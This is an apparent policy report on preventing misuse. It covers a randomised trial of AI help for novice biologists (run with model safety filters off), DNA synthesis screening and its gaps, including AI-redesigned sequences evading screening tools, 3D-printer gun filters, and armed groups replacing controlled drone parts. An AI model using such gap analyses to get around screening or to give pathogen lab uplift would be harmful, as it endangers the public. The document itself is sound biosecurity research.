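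Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, provide the best controlled evidence so far. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together approximated the process of making a virus from its gene sequence. The tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

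The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. The developers' filters for dangerous requests were off.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | Ratio 0.79; 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
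| Succeeded at cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | P = 0.059 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among regular attenders | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | P = 0.025 |
| Estimated success at a typical task | Baseline | 1.42 times the baseline | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was finishing the core tasks. But this is only weak evidence that AI had no effect, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

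Other results lean towards a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group completed the step, and the group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The clearest gain was among regular attenders, but it is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out after the random assignment. The estimate of 1.42 came from an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished.

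More than half of the beginners with only the internet learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, which supports Jia and colleagues' view that basic techniques can be learned quickly. Very few completed the core tasks, which suggests that combining the techniques is much harder. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, as one would expect if part of the difficulty is physical technique.

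The trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so even a large effect would not have shown that a beginner could do the whole job. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a motivated person could become much better at it.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and the policy research institute RAND, published a reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The paper looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces. According to their notebooks, only 29 went into their final attempt with a combination and method that could have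 worked, and 12 people succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent, instead of the 21 per cent that the original count implies. The higher figure probably overstates what the others would have achieved, because people who plan well may also be better at the bench. But it shows that much of what looked like a lack of manual skill came from poor advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and coped worse with poorly worded questions. They expect a new trial to find a larger effect, though the models' better answers alone can't show how large it would be.

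A smaller experiment, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), used an older model, OpenAI's o1. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory background attempted a routine three-day task with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The experiment's observations are more useful than its completion rates. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that took video and audio repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none.

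The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is more positive about AI assistance. It says that in internal studies novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in cell culture and didn't find it. The institute gives no comparison group's success rate for those studies, and people who use AI more may simply be more persistent, so the randomised trial deserves more weight.

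AI makes a much clearer difference to work on paper. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure compared with people using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The proportional increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than an internet-only group on computer-based biology tasks.

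### Newer models

Published tests of the models of late 2026 mostly do not cover hands-on laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects and asked what experiment should come next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This suggests that expert judgement remains difficult for AI as well as for beginners. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, since it rewards agreement with the laboratory's actual decision, when another experiment might have been just as sensible.

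Developers have also begun to test whether a model can do laboratory work without a human. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. A simulation can test planning and the control of automated equipment, but it leaves out much of what goes wrong with living material.

There is less evidence on open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a small trial of planning tasks that compared Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, with Kimi K3, an open model from China. The trial found no significant difference. Kimi K3 is a suitable comparison for estimating marginal risk, but a small trial could easily miss a real effect, and this one didn't involve laboratory work. Reflection AI's laboratory trials were still at an early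 stage in November 2026.

### What this means for open models

If practical skill is the scarce component, a model that teaches it adds more risk than one that repeats published facts. The facts are available in any university library, but someone without colleagues has few other sources of patient help with a failed experiment. That help also makes every public paper more useful to them. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore learn more from watching beginners attempt harmless tasks with the model than from its score on a biology quiz. Watching beginners should also be more informative for a developer that filters biology out of the training data, because the filter may remove facts without removing much of the help.

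Such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, by which time developers had released stronger models. UK AISI estimated in late 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months, so they had probably matched the models in the trial by the spring of 2026. A faster check, suggested by Rodriguez and colleagues' approach, is to test each new model before release on the points where bad advice led earlier participants into mistakes. A model that gets most of these points right would be a strong candidate for a full laboratory trial before anyone publishes its weights.

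Attacks would not rise in direct proportion to skill. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is plausible, because an attacker also needs materials, time and a motive. But it is an informed guess, from a field whose forecasters expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks when 5 per cent did.

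Learning a skill from a model also takes a long time and many questions. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day for eight weeks. Over hundreds of messages, a company that hosts a model could notice that a beginner was working towards something dangerous, as members of a community laboratory might. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can ask the same questions without anyone else seeing them.

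## Checking orders at DNA synthesisers and 3D printers

Someone with the laboratory skills to build a virus from its published sequence would still need the DNA. Most laboratories order DNA by sending a file to a company, which makes the molecules on a machine called a synthesiser and ships them. A 3D printer also turns a file into an object. Both machines are general-purpose, and it is hard to tell from their materials, such as reagents or plastic filament, what they will make. A government can require a check on each order just before the file becomes a physical object, instead of controlling the materials.

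### How a DNA supplier checks an order

Synthesis screening has five steps:

1. The supplier checks who the customer is, where they work and whether that institution plausibly does this kind of research.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known sequences.
3. If the order resembles something dangerous, a specialist reviews it and may ask the customer what it is for.
4. The supplier fills the order or refuses it, and reports suspicious ones to the authorities.
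5. The supplier keeps a record, so that investigators can later find out who ordered what.

*Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes how members of the industry's main association screen orders. Their software finds the known sequence closest to the order and flags the order if that sequence belongs to a harmful pathogen. A person then has to review the flagged order, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives and vaccine developers often have good reasons to order pieces of pathogen DNA.

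Knowing the customer helps a great deal in screening DNA orders. IFP's *Emerging Technology* points out that an order reveals both what someone wants and who wants it. An order for a virus gene is unremarkable from an established vaccine institute but warrants a phone call if it comes from a month-old company with no laboratory address.

### American policy since 2010

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to 2002, when researchers built a virus from its genetic sequence. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance for suppliers of double-stranded DNA on checking customers, checking sequences and keeping records. Companies that ignored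 it saved money and faced no penalty.

In April 2024 the Biden administration's science office, OSTP, issued the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). It required anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers who attested that they screened. The attestation was the weak part because suppliers vouched for themselves.

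President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the framework in January 2025, and in May he issued a new order directing officials to revise or replace the framework. According to EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, the new order called for screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

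*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes a policy that requires recipients of federal life-sciences money to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) or more, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screening systems by trying to evade them. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

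The penalties fall mainly on researchers and their institutions. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Compliance also comes under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. These penalties give universities a strong incentive to comply, but give none to private laboratories that take no federal money.

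*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*, reports the reactions of three American scientists. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will now screen everyone, not only customers with federal grants. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins warns that the policy applies only in the United States and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well.

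Esvelt's hope is reasonable for large suppliers, because running two ordering systems costs money. But nothing requires it, and NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law covering every supplier, reseller and machine maker that sells to American or foreign customers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of an open letter calling for such a law, along with Nobel laureates and the heads of companies that make DNA.

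The industry has reason to ask for regulation because responsible suppliers currently bear a cost that their less careful competitors avoid. A universal rule would remove that disadvantage. It would also fix a problem with certification. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that a bad actor should not be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. But as long as companies can keep selling without certification, a public list of certified suppliers helps a bad actor identify the ones that might.

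### Rules in Britain and Europe

The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission went further in December 2025 by including screening in a proposed biotechnology law, which the European Parliament and member states must approve before it takes effect. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. That could bring in large exporters, but it would have less effect on companies that sell only in their own region. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, has identified more than 700 companies in 81 countries that provide synthetic DNA or RNA.

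### How much DNA goes unchecked

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites expert estimates that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The share of orders screened can differ greatly from the share of suppliers that screen, though people sometimes restate the estimate as 80 per cent of suppliers screening. Suppose one large company fills 80 orders out of 100 and twenty small ones fill one each. If only the large company screens, 80 per cent of orders are screened, but by less than 5 per cent of suppliers. The share of suppliers matters more for deliberate misuse, because someone turned away by one company can try another.

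IFP's goal for 2030 is for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The second target matters because a company can screen every order and still miss dangerous sequences.

A supplier that screens orders sees only its own, so it may miss a pattern spread across several companies. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that software built to recognise known threats is less reliable when AI has redesigned a sequence. Gronvall adds that laboratories can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any made from scratch. Microsoft scientists and several screening organisations found that AI-redesigned sequences could get past screening tools, and improved the tools before publishing their work in *Science* in October 2025.

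The improvements have held up fairly well in later tests. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that, of four repaired tools, two reliably detected AI-redesigned fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the length in the new American policy, and upgrades improved the other two. But developers will have to keep making such repairs. Even Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has long championed screening, says in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that screening could become less robust than it had hoped. It is starting a second programme on contract laboratories, live pathogens and other points in the supply chain.

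### When the synthesiser is in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA. The manufacturer can check the customer when it sells the machine, but after that no outside company sees each order. The 2024 framework covered these sales. The new policy also requires the machine to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, and allows offline use only under conditions that NIST has verified. This restores the check on each order, provided the owner can't easily disable it.

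The rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for older ones, but owners can keep what they have. Benchtop synthesisers could take a growing share of orders away from the companies that do most of the screening today, but Joshua and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines.

### Two state laws on printers

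New York and California have passed laws that would make 3D printers check files in a similar way. New York passed its law first, as part of the state budget in May 2026. Barros Farrar explains in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that a printer sold in the state would compare each design with a database of known firearm parts and refuse to print anything too similar. California's governor signed AB 2047, a bill with the same general aim, on 26 September.

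| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the printer must refuse | Designs sufficiently similar to known firearm parts | Files that would produce a firearm or a device for turning a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun |
| Who sets the standard | The state, advised by a panel of experts | The state Department of Justice, but only after ASTM International publishes an industry standard |
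| When the duty begins | 2029, or later if the panel finds the technology isn't ready | One year after the department publishes its rules |
| Printers already in use | Owners can keep using them | Owners can keep using them |
| Penalties | Felonies for making ghost guns or distributing gun files without the required licences | None in the new law itself |

Under the final text on CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) page, the ban on selling printers without blocking technology depends on a standard from ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards for industry. The Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard for the technology that also shows it is feasible. Once there is one, the department has up to 24 months to issue its own rules, and the ban starts a year later. If a standard is ready at the first check and the department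 uses all its time, the ban would begin around July 2030. A standard published just before the cut-off of 1 July 2029 could delay it until mid-2032. If there is no standard by the cut-off, the department can stop checking and the ban never begins.

That last outcome is quite possible. In *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision*, Stevenson (2026) doubts that ASTM wants to write such a standard and says the law would be "effectively neutered" without one. Stevenson covers the 3D printing trade and dislikes the law, but it does depend on an organisation that California doesn't control.

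*California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) highlights the exemption for existing machines, which arises because the law regulates sales and so doesn't affect printers that people already own and keep. Selling one of those printers second-hand after the ban starts may be illegal, because the text covers any sale in the state and makes no exception for used machines. The law does exempt printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and the department can add further exceptions. It also protects people who share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology.

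California legislators removed most of the enforcement provisions before the bill passed. 3D Printing Industry describes an earlier version with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and a new crime of disabling the blocking technology to make guns. The final law only makes it unlawful to sell a printer without the technology. State lawyers might still be able to use California's general law against unlawful business practices. A user who disables the technology commits no offence under AB 2047, although making the gun may still be illegal under other laws.

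### What supporters and critics expect

Supporters want to prevent people from making ghost guns. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote California's bill, says in *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) that it "stops these weapons at the source". Lieb reports in *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (2026) that gun-safety groups are particularly concerned about children and people with felony convictions, who cannot legally buy a gun but can buy a printer. Eleven states generally prohibit printed guns, and six more require serial numbers on them. Those laws are hard to enforce against someone working at home, so supporters want printers to block attempts to print guns.

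As Barros Farrar notes, supporters of the filter are betting that inconvenience will discourage most would-be gun makers. This seems plausible for a teenager who downloads a well-known file on impulse, but less so for someone who sells guns for a living. A filter that experts can defeat could still do some good, but how much would depend on how many printed guns come from casual users. The national counts of ghost guns don't show this because they don't separate printed guns from other kinds.

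The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks the technology won't work at all. EFF argues that users can alter a design until software no longer recognises it, or build their own printer from widely available equipment. It says guns are harder to recognise than paper money, which has a highly specific design, because countless shapes can perform a gun's few simple mechanical functions. EFF also worries that printers would inspect every file, that large manufacturers would use the rules to lock out competitors, and that a government could later forbid other designs. It made these arguments before New York passed its law, when the proposal also required face-to-face sales and covered computer-controlled cutting machines.

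Engineers raise the more basic problem that software can't always infer a part's purpose from its geometry, because a gun part can have the same shape as a hinge or a tool housing. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a toy-like model of a hand drill that looks rather like a gun. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that a filter might block harmless pipes, or an S-shaped wall hook that resembles a part for converting a weapon to automatic fire. More thorough analysis would reduce these mistakes, but it may need more computing power than a cheap printer has. Sending the file to a remote server would solve that problem, but it would reduce the user's privacy and stop the printer from working offline.

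Companies that sell the technology are more optimistic. A manager at Physna, which develops shape-search software, told Lieb that the method is mature and ready for this use. It probably is mature for finding similar parts in a manufacturer's catalogue, where nobody is hiding anything and an engineer reviews the results. On a printer, the software would have to work without that review, and some users would try to evade it. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that "it's not going to work", though he supports both laws.

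### Ten gun jobs in a million

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose people send a million jobs to 3D printers, and ten are for guns. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real rate.) A filter that catches 95 per cent of gun jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag nine or ten gun jobs and about 10,000 other jobs.

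In a million print jobs that include ten for guns, a filter described as "95 per cent accurate" catches 9.5 of the gun jobs on average. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990 jobs, or about 10,000, so only about one flag in 1,050 is for a gun. Someone whose printer refuses a job is therefore almost certainly trying to make something harmless, although the accuracy figure would suggest the opposite.

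| Filter | Ordinary jobs flagged | Gun jobs caught | Share of flags that are guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 1% false alarms | 10,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Catches 99.9%, 1% false alarms | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Catches 95%, 0.01% false alarms | 100 | 9.5 | 1 in 12 |
| Catches 50%, one false alarm per million | 1 | 5 | 5 in 6 |

Better detection barely helps, because there are so few guns left to find. The filter's usefulness depends mainly on its false-alarm rate. For half of all flagged jobs to be guns, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 ordinary jobs.

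The last row shows a more modest design, a filter that blocks only very close copies of well-known gun files. It would miss many guns, probably more than half once people learned to alter the files, and the people it still caught would be the careless ones. But it would rarely inconvenience anyone else, so it fits the supporters' argument about inconvenience better than a filter designed to recognise every possible gun. An ASTM committee writing a workable standard could sensibly start with this design and publish a maximum false-alarm rate before choosing a detection rate.

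The same arithmetic applies to DNA suppliers, but they can add a second check. Suppose the filter in the first row is followed by a review of the customer, which clears 99 per cent of the ordinary orders flagged and wrongly clears 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. About 100 false alarms remain, along with nine of the ten dangerous orders. One in 12 of the remaining flags is real, which is manageable for an investigator. This assumes that the errors in the two checks are independent. They may not be, since an attacker who can disguise a sequence may also be good at inventing a company.

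Reviewing 10,000 flags at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A DNA supplier can spread the cost of that work over a million orders from laboratories that already expect to wait for delivery. A printer owner, by contrast, wants to start a job that uses a few dollars' worth of plastic, and may have nobody to appeal to if the job is flagged.

### Why DNA is the easier case

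Biologists also have a better list to check orders against. Fairly few known pathogens could cause a catastrophe, and their sequences are available for comparison. Natural variants usually resemble each other because they share ancestors, and even a redesigned protein has to keep working, which limits how far its sequence can change. A gun designer has more freedom to change a part's shape. The list of dangerous sequences is incomplete and new discoveries will add to it, but nobody could compile a comparable list of every shape that might serve as a gun part.

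The law on who may have the product also helps DNA suppliers, who can refuse a stranger but approve a vaccine laboratory that orders the same sequence. A printer has no good way to verify that its user is a licensed gun maker, and in many states an ordinary adult may legally make a gun for personal use. An earlier version of California's bill exempted printers sold only to licensed gun manufacturers, but the final version lets the Department of Justice decide whether to restore that exemption.

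On the five conditions for a chokepoint, the three kinds of machine compare as follows.

| Condition | DNA supplier | Benchtop synthesiser | 3D printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Partly met: hundreds of companies, though large ones fill most orders | Met for now | Not met: many makers, and hobbyists build their own |
| Poor substitutes | Partly met: unscreened suppliers and other ways of altering DNA remain | Partly met, for the same reasons | Not met: gun kits, machine tools and stolen guns |
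| Harmful use is recognisable | Mostly met, from the sequence and the customer together | Partly met: the maker may know the buyer but not each user | Mostly unmet, except for close copies of known files |
| Transactions are visible | Met where suppliers keep records | Met only if the machine must ask for authorisation | Not met |
| An authority can enforce the rule | Partly met: American policy reaches only federally funded buyers | Partly met: older machines fall outside the policy | Mostly unmet: two states, with no technical standard yet |

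DNA suppliers meet enough of these conditions to justify a universal requirement. Most of the gaps in their column come from incomplete coverage, which legislation can improve. The main difficulty with printers is recognising a gun, which a broader law cannot fix. The Scientist objects to state-by-state DNA rules because people could easily get around them, and people could also get around a state's printer rules by buying a printer in another state. But EFF and Barros Farrar both expect manufacturers to build one version for every market if New York and California require blocking. Buying in another state would then be a less effective way to avoid the filter, and buyers elsewhere would get it even though their own legislators had not voted for it.

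A DNA order could also do far more harm than a printed gun. A printer filter that stopped 19 guns in 20 would be a remarkable success, but a screening system that missed one in 20 orders for a pandemic virus could still allow a disaster. This is a good reason to accept more false alarms and delays for DNA orders than for printing. It also means that Gronvall's case for vaccines and hospital preparedness applies even if every supplier screens.

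Benchtop synthesisers could erode DNA's advantage if they become as common in laboratories as 3D printers are among hobbyists. Decker estimates that there are already more than three million 3D printers, so any new rule would leave a huge number of existing machines uncovered. There are far fewer benchtop synthesisers, and their makers often sell the reagents too, which keeps them in touch with owners. Buying back or upgrading the unprotected machines would therefore be much cheaper now than after another decade of sales, and Congress could make it compulsory in the same law that extends screening to private buyers.

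## How armed groups replaced controlled drone parts

Manufacturers, governments and suppliers have all tried to keep small drones and their parts away from armed groups, and many of those groups have found substitutes. These controls have a longer record than synthesis screening and printer filters, which are too new, or have too many gaps, to show how a determined user would respond to them.

A control can do some good even if a group eventually gets round it. It can have four effects:

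- Delay: the group gains the capability later than it otherwise would.
- Higher cost: the group spends more money or effort on each drone.
- Lower quality: the group settles for drones that are less reliable or easier to stop.
- Prevention: the group never gains the capability, or loses it for good.

If attacks continue after a control takes effect, the control may still have had any of the effects other than prevention. A delay can also reduce the total number of attacks. If a group that carries out 60 drone bombings a month loses its supply for a month, 60 bombings don't happen, unless the group makes up for them later. It is least able to make up for them when the war is about to end for other reasons.

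### How the Islamic State organised its programme

The Islamic State began preparing well before its first drone killings in October 2016. As early as 2015, fighters were filling in mission forms, later found in Mosul, that had a tick box for bombing. Rassler reports that a brigade under the group's committee for military manufacturing produced the forms, and that fighters used them in at least two Iraqi provinces. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, has released 21 of the group's internal documents about drones, which cover management as well as purchases. The group ran its rocket and mortar factories similarly, with a central authority setting specifications and collecting production figures.

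Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) gives the most detailed account of where the parts came from. The organisation's investigators examine captured weapons and ask manufacturers and sellers where each item went. They documented 28 quadcopters that Iraqi forces had recovered from the group, and traced seven to ordinary distributors in Kuwait, Lebanon, Singapore, Turkey and Uzbekistan. They could rarely trace a drone much further. One had passed through a small electronics shop in Dubai that kept no record of customers or serial numbers. The United Arab Emirates began requiring people to register drones in May 2017, after the heaviest bombing.

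The group bought materials for explosives very differently. It needed them by the tonne, and many of the orders passed through a few family-linked businesses near the Turkish border with Syria. The investigators found no evidence that these businesses knew whom they were supplying. Conflict Armament Research calls the businesses choke points and concludes that the authorities might have interrupted much of the supply in 2015 if they had identified them. In one case, a small mobile-phone shop ordered six tonnes of an industrial material. An order like that is easy to question, unlike the sale of a single quadcopter to a walk-in customer, so the weapon's explosives had a possible choke point that its quadcopter lacked.

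### Arrests and wary suppliers

Two Bangladeshi brothers ran one of the group's supply networks through companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. In December 2015 a drone strike in Syria killed one brother, and police arrested several associates in Britain and Bangladesh within days. According to Spanish police, the other brother rebuilt the business under a new name, with the same suppliers and customers, and kept sending drones and parts until his arrest in September 2017. The bombing campaign peaked between the two rounds of arrests, so the first round may have slowed the group but didn't prevent the campaign. Rassler thinks other networks were probably supplying drones too, because none of the brothers' recorded purchases came from the retailers that sold nine recovered drones.

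Suppliers varied in how well they noticed suspicious orders. One company accepted 12 orders for the same batch of drone parts in one day, together worth more than $16,000, for delivery to a Turkish city near territory the group held. Another cancelled an order because the delivery address didn't match the one on the payment account. Spotting such signs falls mostly to distributors, because a manufacturer may see only a routine wholesale order.

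Vigilance seems to have worked better against more ambitious projects. In 2015 the group concealed its identity and hired foreign companies to help develop a system for tracking aircraft. Some suppliers became suspicious and ended their contracts early, and Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that anyone completed the system. A specialist who works with a client for months has more chance to notice something odd than a shopkeeper does, and the client has fewer specialists to choose from. But the group might have failed anyway. It also tried to build large jet-powered drones. Investigators learned of an engine in Mosul but found no sign that the group ever flew such a drone. The engine's condition suggests that technicians may not have been able to start it. Lack of skill is a more likely explanation for that failure than controls on parts.

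### Why the bombing stopped

Several things that could have ended the bombing happened within a few months of each other in 2017.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spring | Drone bombings peak at between 60 and more than 100 a month |
| April | News outlets report that DJI has put no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria |
| May | DJI announces that owners must activate their drones online or lose video and most of their range |
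| June | A fighter opposing the group near Raqqa expects 15 or 16 drone attacks in a day |
| July | Iraqi forces complete the recapture of Mosul |
| Summer | American aircraft destroy drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and kill eight commanders involved in the programme |
| September | Reported sightings of the group's drones fall to seven for the month |

No-fly software, or geofencing, could have worked quickly, because DJI could add it to drones it had already sold. But it hadn't stopped the attacks near Raqqa, which were still frequent in June. The group reportedly found ways around the no-fly zone over Mosul, though Rassler notes that nobody had established whether these methods worked. Geofencing also had no effect on drones the group built itself, and it risked grounding the drones Iraqi forces had begun to use against the group.

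The loss of Mosul and the attacks on workshops and pilots seem to explain the collapse better than the software does, though the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. The spring figure counts bombings and the September figure counts sightings, but a fall from dozens of bombings to seven sightings is too large to be explained by the change of measure.

DJI later withdrew the no-fly zones. DJI (2025) says it voluntarily introduced geofencing in 2013, when there were few formal rules for drones, to keep customers from straying near airports or prisons. It replaced the restrictions with warnings in parts of Europe from January 2024 and in the United States a year later. In November 2025 it began doing the same in all its remaining markets. The company argues that pilots are responsible for where they fly, and that authorities can now identify drones by radio. These arguments are reasonable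 for hobbyists in a country with an aviation regulator. Remote identification is much less useful in a war zone, where a hostile pilot has good reason to disable it and the police may be unable to reach the pilot. DJI was able to remove this weak obstacle to armed groups without any government's agreement.

### The spread after 2017

Other fighters copied the Islamic State's methods within months. Iraqi forces were using similar drones by April 2017, and that October Mexican authorities arrested four men who had a drone rigged with an explosive. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, reports in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in attacks in the previous five years. Fifty-eight of them first did so in 2025, when such groups operated drones in at least 17 countries. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center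 argues that changes in components and whole systems during the war in Ukraine keep making it easier for newcomers to start using drones.

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham used drones in the offensive that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, after less than two weeks of fighting. McDonald (2024), in *The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*, says advanced drones and specialised units were important, but attributes the rapid advance mainly to the rebels' professionalisation and the weakness of the regime and its allies.

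The Houthis in Yemen developed drones with a much longer range and have used them against Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Between November 2023 and the end of 2024, they also attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones and missiles. A United Nations arms embargo has applied to them since 2015, but the Lowy Institute notes that they received technical and logistical support from Iran. Their record is therefore better evidence of what a group can do with a state's support than of the effect of controls on what it can buy in shops.

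A state can replace even more controlled parts than an armed group can. Russia began using Iranian-designed attack drones in Ukraine in 2022 and was building its own version by 2023. Investigators kept finding Western electronics in the wreckage despite sanctions. But Russia has factories, engineers, banks and friendly governments, so its success doesn't show that an insurgent group could do the same.

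ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. More than half were by JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, and the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in Mali. Totals for JNIM alone vary. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* cites at least 69 strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since 2023. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports more than 100 cases of drone violence involving the group over three years. The count of 187 attacks mentioned earlier runs to mid-November 2026. These sources cover different dates and areas and may define an attack differently, so the differences between their totals don't measure growth.

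Counts of drone attacks in Colombia vary widely by source. The Guardian reports that ACLED recorded 38 attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, roughly a fourfold increase. The defence ministry recorded none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, more than a fivefold increase in the last year. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities to 41, so the rise was not just a few units attacking more often.

ACLED's figures are lower than the number of strikes. *The war from the sky* (ACLED, 2025) explains that ACLED counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event. If a drone drops a bomb during a gunfight, ACLED records the whole incident as a battle. The number of drone events can therefore fall when fighters start using drones alongside ground troops, even if they use as many drones as before.

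### China's export controls and the war in Myanmar

Myanmar is the best test of a control on drone parts, because its resistance groups depend heavily on commercial drones and China makes most of them. The groups have been fighting the army since it seized power in 2021. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, cites more than 2,100 drone strikes by these groups at over 600 locations and thinks there were probably many more.

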